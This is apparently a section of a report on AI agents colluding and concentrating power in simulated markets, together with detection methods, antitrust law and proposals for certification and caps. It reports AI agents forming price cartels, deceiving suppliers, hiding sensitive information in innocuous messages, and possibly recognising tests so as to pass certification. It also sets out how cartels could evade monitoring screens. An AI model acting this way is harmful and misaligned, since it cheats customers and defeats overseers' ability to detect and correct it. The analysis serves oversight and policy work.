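Agents in those pricing experiments could not communicate with each other. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tries to make as much money as it can. The Arena version puts several agents' machines at the same location and lets the agents email each other, so they can collude explicitly. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices in an early Arena test.

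Later models differed a lot in how readily they colluded. In five games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, and GPT 5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and a larger share of them were about coordination.

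In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found across nine models that written reasoning was not a dependable guide to how collusively an agent priced. That is a reason for caution even when an agent's motives look easy to read, as when Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then considered proposing it anyway as "market stabilization".

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 played six games. According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then complained to the game's managers and asked them to punish Opus.

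Sol's one-cent price cut took all of Opus's water customers, which closely fits the cartel model, but the punishment was much weaker than in the model. Opus took back its share of sales but left the price only a cent lower, so Sol gained a day of extra sales and lost almost nothing. Cartels that punish cheating so lightly shouldn't last, and these didn't. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games but broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one.

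Two months later, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games without colluding, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). All three still deceived their suppliers. It's hard to tell whether newer models are less inclined to form cartels, because there were few games and each agent faced different rivals. The agents in the July test also knew they were in a simulation and might behave differently with real customers.

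### The Crash

Some agents have the opposite problem and compete until they go bankrupt. In "The Crash", the other half of the Agent Bazaar study, Karten and colleagues had five sellers offer the same product for 365 simulated days. Each seller started with $500 and paid $1 per unit plus $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers arrived each day, and each bought from the cheapest seller it could see. The researchers ran each setting three times.

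When customers could compare three sellers, 87 per cent of the sellers running on Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67 per cent of those on GPT 5.4. They had undercut each other until they were selling below cost. The survivors then raised their prices to more than three times the unit cost. The sellers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived, and their price settled at $1.94.

Sonnet's result, which Karten and colleagues treat as a healthy market, might be tacit collusion. If each customer bought one unit, a seller with a fifth of the market would have had to charge about $1.33 to cover its supplies and overheads. The experiment didn't test whether Sonnet's sellers were punishing price cuts, so the gap between their prices and that figure doesn't establish whether they were colluding. Either way, their customers paid much less than customers in markets where only one seller survived.

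The researchers tried to prevent crashes by telling some sellers to keep their prices above cost and not to follow rivals' price cuts. When customers could see three sellers, bankruptcies fell to 7 per cent only when all five Gemini sellers had this instruction. When customers could see all five, at least 65 per cent of sellers failed even when all of them had it. Reinforcement learning worked better. A small Qwen model trained this way kept its price near $2, and sellers' survival in its training markets rose from 21 to 87 per cent. But if the owners of real parsers all told their agents never to follow a price cut, customers would have good reason to suspect a cartel.

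The simulation's rules probably made crashes more likely. A daily tax took 5 per cent of each seller's cash, which would halve an idle seller's savings in two weeks, so few sellers could survive a long price war. The agents also saw only the last three days of their own history, which may be too little for them to learn that cutting prices starts a war. The simulation had five sellers, the number at which collusion almost disappeared in Keppo and colleagues' tests.

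### Do these results apply to real markets?

Sceptics say that the collusion results come from artificial markets with very few sellers. Real sellers have different costs, face uncertain demand and meet new competitors. Telling an agent to maximise profit over repeated rounds in a small closed market may also prompt it to apply textbook economics, which it might not do in a messier setting.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that this objection would rule out learning anything from simulations. Nobody knows the true demand in a real market, so nobody can measure exactly how far profits exceed the competitive level. The paper also argues that simple experiments probably understate the risk, because real markets often have predictable seasons and the same competitors year after year, which make coordination easier. Adding random noise to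 the paper's own market made collusion worse, if anything.

The first reply goes too far. Keppo and colleagues' experiments were also simulations, and they found that ordinary differences between sellers weakened collusion considerably. Real markets can provide evidence too, though it is less exact. Assad and colleagues' (2024) study of German petrol stations found that pricing software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This supports both sides, because the effect occurs outside simulations but one seller without the software may be enough to prevent it.

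The second reply is convincing for petrol stations, which can't easily move and have the same neighbours for years. It's less convincing for parsers, because anyone can list a new one in minutes and the registry may have hundreds. But if buyers' agents consider only the three with the best ratings, a cartel needs only those three, and a cheaper newcomer can't break it until it has earned a rating high enough to be considered.

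## Detecting and punishing collusion

The registry's operator can see that the three top-rated parsers have charged two cents a page for six months, although each page costs them only one cent to process. The three could be a cartel, or each could simply have neglected to change its price. The operator might try to find out by reading what the agents wrote while setting their prices.

Lee and Park's results cast doubt on this, and *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports an experiment that points the same way. The researchers used steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity, to make a small DeepSeek model more or less collusive. Its profits went from 1 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels at one extreme of steering to 78 per cent at the other. Another copy of the model read the reasoning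 and put the chance of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout, and six other models also failed to notice the change. An overseer therefore has to rely mainly on what agents do.

### What an overseer can look for

The simplest warning sign is a price that stays high and hardly varies. Competing sellers should cut their prices when their costs fall, so the operator could look for parsers that still charge two cents after their base model becomes cheaper. But a small seller may keep a round price out of habit, and sellers on the same base model have similar costs, so their prices may move together even without collusion. A cartel that knows about this check can add small random changes to its prices and keep the average at two cents.

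When buyers invite bids for large jobs, the members of a cartel can take turns winning them. If three evenly matched parsing agents bid independently for twelve jobs, the chance that they win in perfect rotation is about 1 in 89,000. Honest sellers can also produce this pattern if each is too busy to bid low while it finishes its last job. A cartel can avoid the pattern by using a shared random number to choose each winner, which makes the results look like those of three equal competitors.

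Cartel members that hold back to let another win a job may want compensation, so money may move in a circle, with the winner of each job paying the losers for "subcontracting". Payments between honest agents can also form a circle, as when a parser pays a translator that pays a data vendor that pays the parser. Cartel members can disguise their payments by overpaying for real work, or avoid them by letting the losers win next time.

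One way to look for collusion is to flag groups of agents that deal only with each other. Such agents may be inflating one another's records or shutting out a rival, but they may also belong to one company or work in a language that few other agents handle. A colluding group can avoid being flagged by buying a few cheap services from outsiders. This screen would also miss collusion among, for example, three parsing agents that sell to everyone and may never trade with each other.

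If the operator charges sellers a small fee per page, it can also test for collusion by waiving the fee for one parser chosen at random. A competing parser would probably use the saving to undercut the others, while a cartel member would keep its price at two cents. The operator could instead show one parser to fewer buyers and see whether it cuts its price to win them back. An honest parser might not react if it expects the change to be brief or updates its prices once a month. A colluding agent that recognises the test can cut its price until the test ends. Frequent fee changes for all sellers would make a test harder to spot.

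Messages between agents are much stronger evidence of collusion. Some agents in Andon Labs' simulations openly proposed cartels by email, but agents may become more careful if they expect someone to read their messages. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, cites research in which agents that had been told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather.

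### Why most flagged groups may be innocent

Suppose a platform has 10,000 groups of competing sellers and 1 per cent of them collude. A screen catches 90 per cent of the cartels and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the innocent groups. It flags 90 guilty groups and 495 innocent ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged groups are guilty. If the operator took the deposits of every flagged group, it would punish more than five innocent groups for each cartel it caught.

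Repeated screening raises the risk of a false alarm. If the screen runs every month and its errors are independent, an innocent group has a 46 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in a year.

A second screen with the same error rates would leave 81 guilty groups and about 25 innocent ones if the two screens' errors were independent. Often, though, the errors will be correlated. For example, three honest parsers built on the same base model could set off both a screen for steady prices and one for simultaneous price changes.

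The results also depend on how common collusion is. If 20 per cent of the groups colluded, the first screen would flag 1,800 guilty groups and 400 innocent ones. Nobody knows the real rate in agent markets, so it makes sense to treat a flag as a reason to investigate. It also makes sense to screen markets with few sellers first, because most of the pricing experiments found more collusion among two or three similar agents than among five.

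### An experiment with automatic penalties

When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had pairs of language models decide how much to produce, a written ban on collusion worked barely better than having no rules. They also tested a system that detects collusion and punishes it without waiting for an investigation. Each model ran a firm that could make up to 100 units a round, divided between two products, at costs such as $40 for one and $50 for the other. The firms couldn't message each other, but each saw up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities, profits and market shares and could leave notes for itself.

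The written ban covered coordinating output, dividing up products and restricting production. The system instead enforced a "governance graph", a public file that lists the statuses a firm can have, the evidence that moves it between them and the penalties that follow.

A program called the Oracle checked public market data for four warning signs:

- firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time
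- firms' outputs staying unusually close together
- one firm dominating a product
- a firm concentrating on one product

The Oracle used fixed thresholds and no language model. A second program, the Controller, could move a firm from active to warned, then fined, then suspended. Fines were 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm had to stop production for a set period, such as five rounds. Two clean rounds earned a credit that reduced a later fine, and continued good behaviour restored a firm's standing. The Controller could apply only the penalties in the published file, and it recorded each decision in a permanent log. Every round, each firm's prompt showed its own status and its rival's.

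The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how much more the firms had divided up the products than independent firms would be expected to. The table gives the average scores for 15 runs per pairing under each set of rules.

| Models running the two firms | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
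| GPT-5 Mini, both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All 90 runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban seemed to reduce it when Grok ran both firms and to increase it when GPT-5 Mini did, though with 15 runs each, either result could be chance. Mixing models made little difference.

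The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The firms' total profit was 16 per cent lower than with no rules, partly because of the fines.

The scores may overstate how much customers gained. They measure dominance and specialisation, which are also two of the Oracle's warning signs, and the notices told firms in trouble to diversify. A firm could therefore improve its score by dividing production more evenly between the products while keeping total output low. The experiment had no firms known to be competing honestly, so it can't show how often the Oracle would fine innocent ones. The researchers set the thresholds to keep false alarms low and acknowledge that firms might learn to game them.

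Real markets would be harder to police. The simulated firms couldn't leave and return under new names, and the Oracle saw everything they produced. Suspending one of only two firms also gives the other a temporary monopoly.

As with deposits, the penalties have to be larger where detection is less certain. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the condition for deterrence as

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, S is the expected size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Each of the three parsers makes $100 a day from the cartel and would make nothing under competition. If p is one in four, the penalty has to be at least $400 for each day of collusion. A fine of one day's full profit would deter them only if they were certain to be caught.

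A similar idea worked less well in *Collusion Risks*, perhaps because the fines were small. A language model acted as a "warden" and fined two pricing agents, usually a few per cent of their profits. The agents' profits fell only from 44 to 39 per cent of the way to the monopoly level, a drop that could be due to chance. The two studies also used different markets, so it's hard to say how much of the difference in results comes from the size of the fines.

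### What the law prohibits

A platform can write its own rules, but courts generally need more than high prices to punish a seller. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Three parsers that each watch the listed prices and decide not to undercut them haven't necessarily agreed to anything. A judge would also find it hard to write an order against this, since a seller can't be expected to ignore its rivals' prices. *Collusion Risks* argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it difficult to sustain, and that this reason no longer holds with AI agents.

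Courts can infer an agreement from parallel prices if there is enough other evidence. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let a case proceed against twelve makers of containerboard, the material used for cardboard boxes. Buyers alleged seven rounds of increases that raised prices by about 30 per cent, and the judge found a conspiracy plausible for six of them, according to A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026). The manufacturers blamed rising costs and pandemic demand, but the judge was struck by an allegation that they had all raised prices by $50 a ton on the same day, after two and a half years without an increase. A New York judge permanently dismissed claims against three producers of concrete additives because the buyers hadn't adequately alleged a conspiracy or synchronised increases, as reported in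 Law360's *Concrete Giants Duck Price-Fixing MDL Again, For Good*.

Same-day price changes are much weaker evidence of collusion among AI agents than among cardboard makers, because agents can reprice within seconds. Recent cases about pricing software have relied instead on evidence of whether the software pools rivals' confidential data.

Two appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about the same software, which recommends room rates to casino hotels. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim about hotels in Las Vegas. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived one about hotels in Atlantic City. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) explains that the two complaints made different allegations. The Las Vegas customers had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with each other, and hadn't alleged that the software used one hotel's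 confidential data to advise another.

In the Atlantic City complaint, each hotel supplied current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to software that used the combined data to recommend rates to all of them. The hotels allegedly accepted about 90 per cent of the recommendations, and rates rose even as occupancy fell. The Third Circuit held that these allegations, if true, could support a finding of price-fixing, but said there was nothing inherently wrong with pricing algorithms.

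Pooled data matters because it connects the sellers. A hotel that hands over its occupancy figures, knowing that its rivals do the same, has joined a shared arrangement even if the hotels never speak. A buyer could bring a similar case if the three parsers send their order volumes to one pricing service, but neither ruling would help the buyer much if the parsers' agents only read public listings. Using the same base model probably isn't enough for a case either, unless its developer uses one seller's confidential data to advise another.

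The settlement between the US government and RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, follows the same principle. A federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Under the terms described in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software can use the landlord's own data and public data to recommend a rent but, with narrow exceptions, no rival's private data. RealPage can train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from an active lease. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that federal guidance withdrawn in 2023 had treated data more than three months old as unlikely to cause problems.

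RealPage also can't make it hard for landlords to reject a recommendation. If the software limits how fast rents can change, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases. Software that allowed rises of 5 per cent but cuts of only 1 per cent would push rents up over time. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

In Common Dreams, Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project called the RealPage deal a sham, arguing that fixing prices with public data is still price-fixing. His objection applies strongly to agent markets, where payments on a public blockchain can show everyone what each seller charges. In July 2026 the Justice Department (2026) filed further terms in the case, under which data doesn't become non-public just because a third party sells it by subscription. A service that sold parsers a feed of their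 rivals' blockchain payments might therefore count as using public data.

US penalties may become harsher. Kelley Drye's *McDonald’s AI Pricing Lawsuit Highlights Growing Antitrust Risk* (2026) quotes a Justice Department official as saying that criminal enforcement is possible when competitors share a pricing tool and understand that it will use their private data to set each other's prices. California has passed a law to protect plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy, according to *Collusion Risks*.

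### Europe's wider rules

EU law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so firms can break it by coordinating through contact or shared information without reaching an agreement. The OECD gives the example of competitors that use the same pricing tool when they know, or should know, that it aligns their behaviour. Exchanging information can be an offence in itself in the EU. In the United States it isn't automatically illegal, and the Third Circuit treated it as a sign of an underlying agreement. EU law does allow firms to adapt to their rivals' behaviour if they decide independently, so parsing agents that only watched each other's prices would probably be within the law.

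The European Commission has at least one case on pricing algorithms in preparation, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

British law also covers agreements and concerted practices, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may be able to deal with coordination through a market investigation, without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding. Market investigations are therefore one of the few existing tools that could reach tacit collusion between agents. For instance, the CMA might require a registry to delay publishing what each seller was paid, so that a parsing agent could offer an unannounced discount without its rivals matching it the same day.

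The CMA says it is screening markets for algorithmic collusion. It can fine a business up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover, and it offers up to £250,000 to people who report cartels. Its leniency policy now covers firms that confess to exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Mayer Brown reports that in February 2026 the CMA began investigating whether major hotel chains had shared information through a data service. The CMA has also told businesses that they are fully responsible under consumer law for what their AI agents do, even if another company supplied the agent. Mayer Brown expects competition authorities across Europe to take a similar approach.

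### Certifying agents before they set prices

*Collusion Risks* proposes testing agents before they are allowed to make market decisions. It argues that neither the owner's instructions nor the agent's reasoning reliably reveals collusion, so regulators should assume that reasoning agents will collude and require their owners to show otherwise.

The tests would place an agent in simulated markets with copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors. Examiners would keep the tests off the public internet and change them often. They would judge an agent by its prices as well as its profits. The DeepSeek agent that was told not to collude could pass a test based on profits alone, because it charged so much that it lost sales. A certificate would apply to one fixed prompt template, and retraining the model or adding instructions would void it.

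Some evidence suggests that agents could be made to pass the test. Steering the DeepSeek model towards competition lowered its average price to $1.494, about two cents above the competitive level. The technique also worked with three sellers, on different price scales and in larger models from another family. But it requires access to the model's internals, which agent owners who rent GPT, Claude or Gemini don't have. Anyone with access could remove or reverse the steering after the test.

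An agent might also recognise the test and behave well only until it passes. *Collusion Risks* compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. It suggests checking the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised the test, since its written reasoning may not show this.

Some critics object that people may legally watch their rivals and match their prices, so a ban on agents that do the same would hold software to a stricter standard. Others think existing law is adequate because courts already infer agreements from economic evidence. Still others think certification is premature while models are changing so fast. *Collusion Risks* replies that punishing sellers for high prices alone would catch honest firms, since high prices often have innocent causes, and that waiting for proof of an agreement would miss colluding agents.

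That reply makes a good case for testing, but the presumption that every reasoning agent will collude goes too far. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, collusion almost disappeared with five sellers, and in tests by Bichler and colleagues, it depended heavily on how owners set up their agents. An agent that competes in one market may collude in another, so a broad certificate wouldn't guarantee much, and one for a single product and prompt would have to be renewed constantly. If small parsers couldn't afford the renewals, the market would have fewer sellers and cartels would be easier to sustain. Testing pricing agents that many competitors use would probably make more sense than testing every parser in a registry.

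### What identity records add

By the time an investigator establishes that the three parsers colluded, their owners may have replaced them and closed the accounts. Identity records can still show who owned each agent on the day it set a price, so an authority knows whom to fine. If the records include attestation, they can also show which program the agent was running that day.

An investigator can also use the records to tell whether the three parsers have separate owners, and so might be a cartel, or secretly belong to one owner. If the owners are separate but the parsers use the same pricing service, the investigator can check that service for pooled data.

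Identity records don't prove that anyone coordinated. If three parsing agents each sign an offer of two cents a page, the signatures show who made the offers but not whether the agents agreed on the price. If one agent had emailed the others to propose a minimum price, its signature would make the email hard to disown, but the evidence of collusion would be the email's text and the others' replies.

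## Measuring and limiting concentration

Suppose the investigation clears the three parsers, and over the next year one of them takes most of the work because it is cheaper and has better ratings. It has done this without cheating customers or fixing prices with a rival. But once its rivals have shrunk or closed, it can charge more, and a single fault in its software would affect most of the market.

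Anyone who wants to limit that kind of power has to measure it first, and the result depends heavily on what they count.

### One market measured three ways

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It takes each party's share of the market in per cent, squares it and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and n parties of equal size score 10,000/n. Squaring makes large parties count for more than their share.

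If four owners do all the parsing in a market, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of the squared shares) is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Now each owner spreads its work evenly over ten names. The largest owner has ten agents with 4 per cent each, and the registry lists forty sellers. The index calculated over names is 10 × (4² + 3² + 2² + 1²) = 300. Splitting every share over k equal names divides the index by k, so owners can make it as low as they like without losing any customers.

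Finally, suppose all forty agents run on two base models, which handle 70 and 30 per cent of the work. The index calculated by model is then 4,900 + 900 = 5,800.

| What the index counts | Shares of the work | HHI | Number of equal parties with the same HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 40, 30, 20 and 10% | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Names | Ten each with 4, 3, 2 and 1% | 300 | 33 |
| Base models | 70 and 30% | 5,800 | 1.7 |

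Owners set prices, so the figure of 3,000 is the one to use for judging whether buyers might be overcharged. The figure of 5,800 indicates the risk of shared failures, because a trick that works on the larger model would affect 70 per cent of the work, however many owners there were. The figure of 300 mostly measures how many names the owners registered.

Each owner's share of orchestration and of computing power may also be worth measuring. An orchestrating system splits a job into parts and picks an agent for each. If one such system handles 80 per cent of orders, its owner can decide which parsing agents survive, even if it does no parsing itself. An owner with only 10 per cent of sales but most of the available machines could expand quickly.

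*AgentCity*, the proposal for governing economies of agents, applies the index to agents' shares of the tasks. It converts the result into a fairness score from 0 for a monopoly to 1,000 for an even split, and uses 600 as a threshold. If the score falls linearly as the index rises, one agent out of forty could do about 64 per cent of the tasks and still pass. An owner of all forty agents would get 1,000 by dividing the tasks evenly among them.

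A cap on each agent's market share doesn't stop an owner from gaining a larger share through several agents. If no agent may do more than 25 per cent of the work, an owner with ten agents that each do 4 per cent still controls 40 per cent of it. The cap has to apply to owners, so whoever enforces it needs to know which agents belong to whom, and ERC-8004's registries don't verify that.

Company names aren't enough to measure concentration either, because one owner can control several companies. If the owner with 20 per cent of the market secretly bought the one with 10 per cent, the true index would rise from 3,000 to 3,400, but the index calculated from a registry that listed the two companies separately would stay at 3,000.

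### Popular agents can take more jobs

When a good accountant is fully booked, new customers have to go to someone else. But the owner of a popular agent can run more copies of it as long as computing power is available, so the best-rated seller may never have to turn anyone away.

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated freelance platform to study this. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. The platform scores each bid by

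score = (reputation)^0.6 × (budget / bid)^0.4,

adds some random noise, and matches agents to jobs up to a maximum number per agent. Good work raises an agent's reputation for that type of job, which helps it win the next one.

The formula gives established agents a large advantage. Suppose an agent with a reputation of 0.9 bids the customer's full budget. Ignoring the noise, a rival with a reputation of 0.6 has to bid about 54 per cent of the budget to match its score. The rival may be just as skilled but have had less work to show it.

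In 20 runs with 100 agents that acted at random, Chiu and colleagues found that raising the number of jobs an agent could take at once gave the agents with the best reputations a disproportionate share of the work. The effect was strongest when every job needed the same skill. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 if one agent gets everything, was 0.70 with a single type of job. It was 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could specialise and had a separate reputation for each skill.

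Since these agents had no strategy, the platform's rules were enough to produce the inequality. The lower figure does not rule out a near-monopoly for customers who need a particular type of job. If each of the 64 types had its own dominant agent, work would still be spread fairly evenly over the whole market.

In a separate experiment, eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for 16 jobs a round over 100 rounds. The two most successful models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5, got on average about 15 and 14 per cent of the market across ten runs. The concentration index computed from the ten agents' average shares is about 1,160, not far above the 1,000 that ten equal shares would give.

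In the experiment, no agent could take more than three jobs a round, or about 19 per cent of those on offer. The leading agents were fairly close to that limit, so the results can't show how large they would have grown without it.

GPT-OSS-120B won mainly on price, with winning bids averaging 55 per cent of the budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly better reputation but got only 11 per cent of the market. Agents prompted to assess their own skills, watch rivals and plan ahead got 1.5 times the market share of agents using the same model with standard prompts. That advantage may not last, since rivals can copy a prompt more easily than a long record.

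### Similar models choose the same seller

Buyers' agents can also concentrate a market by all preferring the same seller. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents each booked a truck every day for 30 days. The 20 trucking companies, or carriers, differed in price, capacity and rating. Each agent ranked three carriers, and the highest-ranked one with room took the load. Carriers that turned work away raised their prices the next day.

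On the first day, the most popular carrier was the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the run. The agents hadn't copied each other, because none had chosen before. The same carrier remained the most popular when the researchers kept the carriers the same and switched the agents from GPT to Claude or Gemini.

The market then corrected part of this. The top three carriers' share of first choices fell from 79 per cent on the first day to about 42 per cent, still more than double what random choice would produce. Agents that couldn't get the favourite, or didn't want to pay its rising price, tried newcomers. One carrier with a true reliability of 0.90 began with a rating of 0.25 from four early reviews and ended the month at 0.84 after carrying 81 loads. The correction cost customers money, because the average price rose by about 80 per cent.

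Capacity limits did the most to reduce the early favourite's share. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond at a fifth of the speed, the first day's favourite declined more slowly but ended with nearly the same share. Capacity limits may do less to prevent concentration in markets for software services. A carrier runs out of trucks, but a parsing service can often run more copies, so all the buyers could stay with their first choice and newcomers might never get a trial.

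Better ratings didn't reduce concentration in a simulation of 30 markets. Ten markets had live customer ratings, ten had ratings frozen at their starting values and ten showed each carrier's true reliability. The top three carriers together ended with an average of 46 per cent of first choices with live ratings, 43 per cent with frozen ratings and 46 per cent when true reliability was shown. Their share was equally unpredictable in all three cases, ranging from 31 to 69 per cent across individual markets. Most of that variation came from differences between the simulated markets, such as which carriers were in them.

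Accurate ratings may still be useful despite this result. In the simulation, unreliable carriers got worse reviews but delivered as often as reliable ones, so agents lost nothing by ignoring reliability. If a low-rated parser really invented figures, buyers would have more reason to act on its rating. The study had ten runs for each type of rating, so it could also have missed a difference of less than about ten percentage points.

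Showing how much room each carrier had left that day worked much better. It cut the top three's share from 46 to 29 per cent and doubled the customers' gains from trade, because fewer loads went undelivered. On the first day, the HHI of first choices was 1,100 with this information and 3,100 without it. A registry could similarly show each parser's queue length, though this would spread demand only if the popular parsers had queues.

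Shorter lists also reduced concentration. With GPT agents, the top three carriers got no more than about 31 per cent of first choices when each agent saw up to ten carriers, compared with 43 per cent when it saw all 20. The platform drew each list at random, so the favourite was often missing. A registry that always showed the ten best-rated sellers would increase concentration.

Mixing GPT, Claude and Gemini agents in one market had no clear effect, perhaps because all three tended to choose the same carriers at the start. Requiring buyers' agents to use a variety of base models might therefore do little to spread demand, even if it reduced the risk of shared failures. However, all the agents had nearly the same prompt, and agents built and instructed by different companies would probably make the same choices less often.

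### Google DeepMind's anti-monopoly measures

Tomašev and colleagues worry that a group of agents could outcompete the rest of the market and then use its resources to resist attempts to control it. The limits they propose would apply to single agents, groups of agents, orchestrating systems and owners.

Proposed limits on concentration include taxes on excessive or dangerous accumulation of power and computing capacity, and extra checks on anyone who seems to be seeking too much power. Overseers could identify powerful parties by adapting the methods sociologists use to find influential people in a network. Because those methods are based on who is connected to whom, overseers would also have to consider each agent's tools and resources.

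Some measures would act automatically inside the market. If one group of agents suddenly took an unusual share of computing power, the market could raise that group's transaction costs or limit how many requests it could send. If an agent created new agents too quickly, the market could quarantine it and set strict quotas.

The framework doesn't define how much power is too much. Publishing a fixed limit wouldn't solve the problem, because agents are likely to stay just below it. Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to use hidden triggers that change over time, as financial auditors do. That seems reasonable for deciding whom to inspect, but it wouldn't work for a tax, since owners have to know what they owe.

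### Caps, taxes, inspections and break-ups

A cap on market share can remove competition in a small market. In the example with four owners, a cap of 25 per cent would give each of them a quarter of the work if buyers still wanted every page parsed. The result would be much the same as if a cartel had divided up the market, because even the owner of the worst parser would be sure of a quarter and no owner would gain anything by cutting prices.

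A cap on computing power doesn't require anyone to define a market first. But an owner can rent machines from several companies or through a subsidiary, so someone has to add up each owner's rentals to enforce the cap.

A tax whose rate rises with market share is more flexible, because a seller that is much better than its rivals can stay large if it pays the tax. Suppose the four owners together earn $100,000 a month. Each owner pays nothing on its first $20,000, which is 20 per cent of the market, then 10 per cent on the next $10,000 and 30 per cent on the rest. The largest owner earns $40,000, so it pays $1,000 + $3,000 = $4,000.

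Even the top rate, a 30 per cent tax on revenue, might not stop the seller from growing. A page sells for two cents and costs one cent to process, so each extra page still earns 0.4 cents after tax. The rate would have to exceed 50 per cent to make growth unprofitable, and more than that for a seller with lower costs. The seller's owner might also pass some of the tax on to customers.

The business could split into two companies with 20 per cent each and owe nothing, saving $4,000 a month for a registration fee that might be $60. The tax authority would have to find out who controls both companies.

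*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, the March 2026 design that would ban offending owners from deploying agents, also includes a progressive anti-monopoly tax. Its research plan leaves the tax rates, the HHI thresholds and the cost to the economy to future work. Those are the hard parts of such a tax, so the design is far from ready for a market to adopt.

Extra inspection does less damage than a tax or a cap if the threshold is wrong. A market could require any owner with more than 30 per cent of the work to disclose its agents, its computing contracts and any deals that stop customers from using a rival. An honest owner would lose some time and privacy but no customers. But inspection alone doesn't reduce anyone's share, so the inspector needs power to act on what it finds.

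Portable reputation would let a seller take its ratings to another market. A parsing agent with 212 good ratings on one platform is less likely to leave if it has to start again with none, so portability makes it easier for new platforms to attract sellers. But it could increase concentration among the sellers themselves, because a dominant parsing agent would enter every new market with a record that no local newcomer could match. Keeping a separate score for each type of job, as Chiu and colleagues suggest, would at least prevent an agent from winning translation work on the basis of its parsing record.

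The most drastic tool is to break up a large owner, but courts are reluctant to do this even after finding that a company broke the law. In September 2026 a US judge declined to make Google sell its advertising exchange, although the court had ruled that Google held illegal monopolies in advertising technology. She instead ordered Google to work with rival software and let publishers export their data, with monitoring for six years, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

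Breaking up an agent business might be easier in one respect, because each successor could have a full copy of the software. Splitting the largest of the four owners into equal halves would cut the index over owners from 3,000 to 2,200 but leave the index over base models at 5,800. The two halves would also start out with nearly identical agents, and in several pricing experiments pairs of such agents kept prices high without any agreement.

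### When size comes from quality

A parser may have 40 per cent of the market because it makes the fewest mistakes. A cap would then force some of its customers to use worse parsers, and a tax would penalize it for being accurate.

The freight study gives this objection some support. In one run, agents that prioritised reliability chose carriers with an average true reliability of 0.88, compared with 0.45 for agents that prioritised cost. Each group had a few favourites that suited its needs, so part of the remaining concentration reflected sensible choices. In another run under the same rules, one carrier got 58 to 68 per cent of first choices from three of the five groups, and four carriers got none.

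An overseer can look at how a seller keeps its market share as well as how large that share is. If the seller is a parsing agent, for example, the overseer could test a sample of its work against its rivals' and check whether customers are free to leave. If the agent is better and customers can leave, there is little reason to intervene, unless a single failure would do too much harm. The overseer would need to repeat the test in case the agent's owner switched to a cheaper base model.

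This is a good argument for starting with inspections and keeping taxes and caps for very large shares.

### Whether a few large owners are easier to oversee

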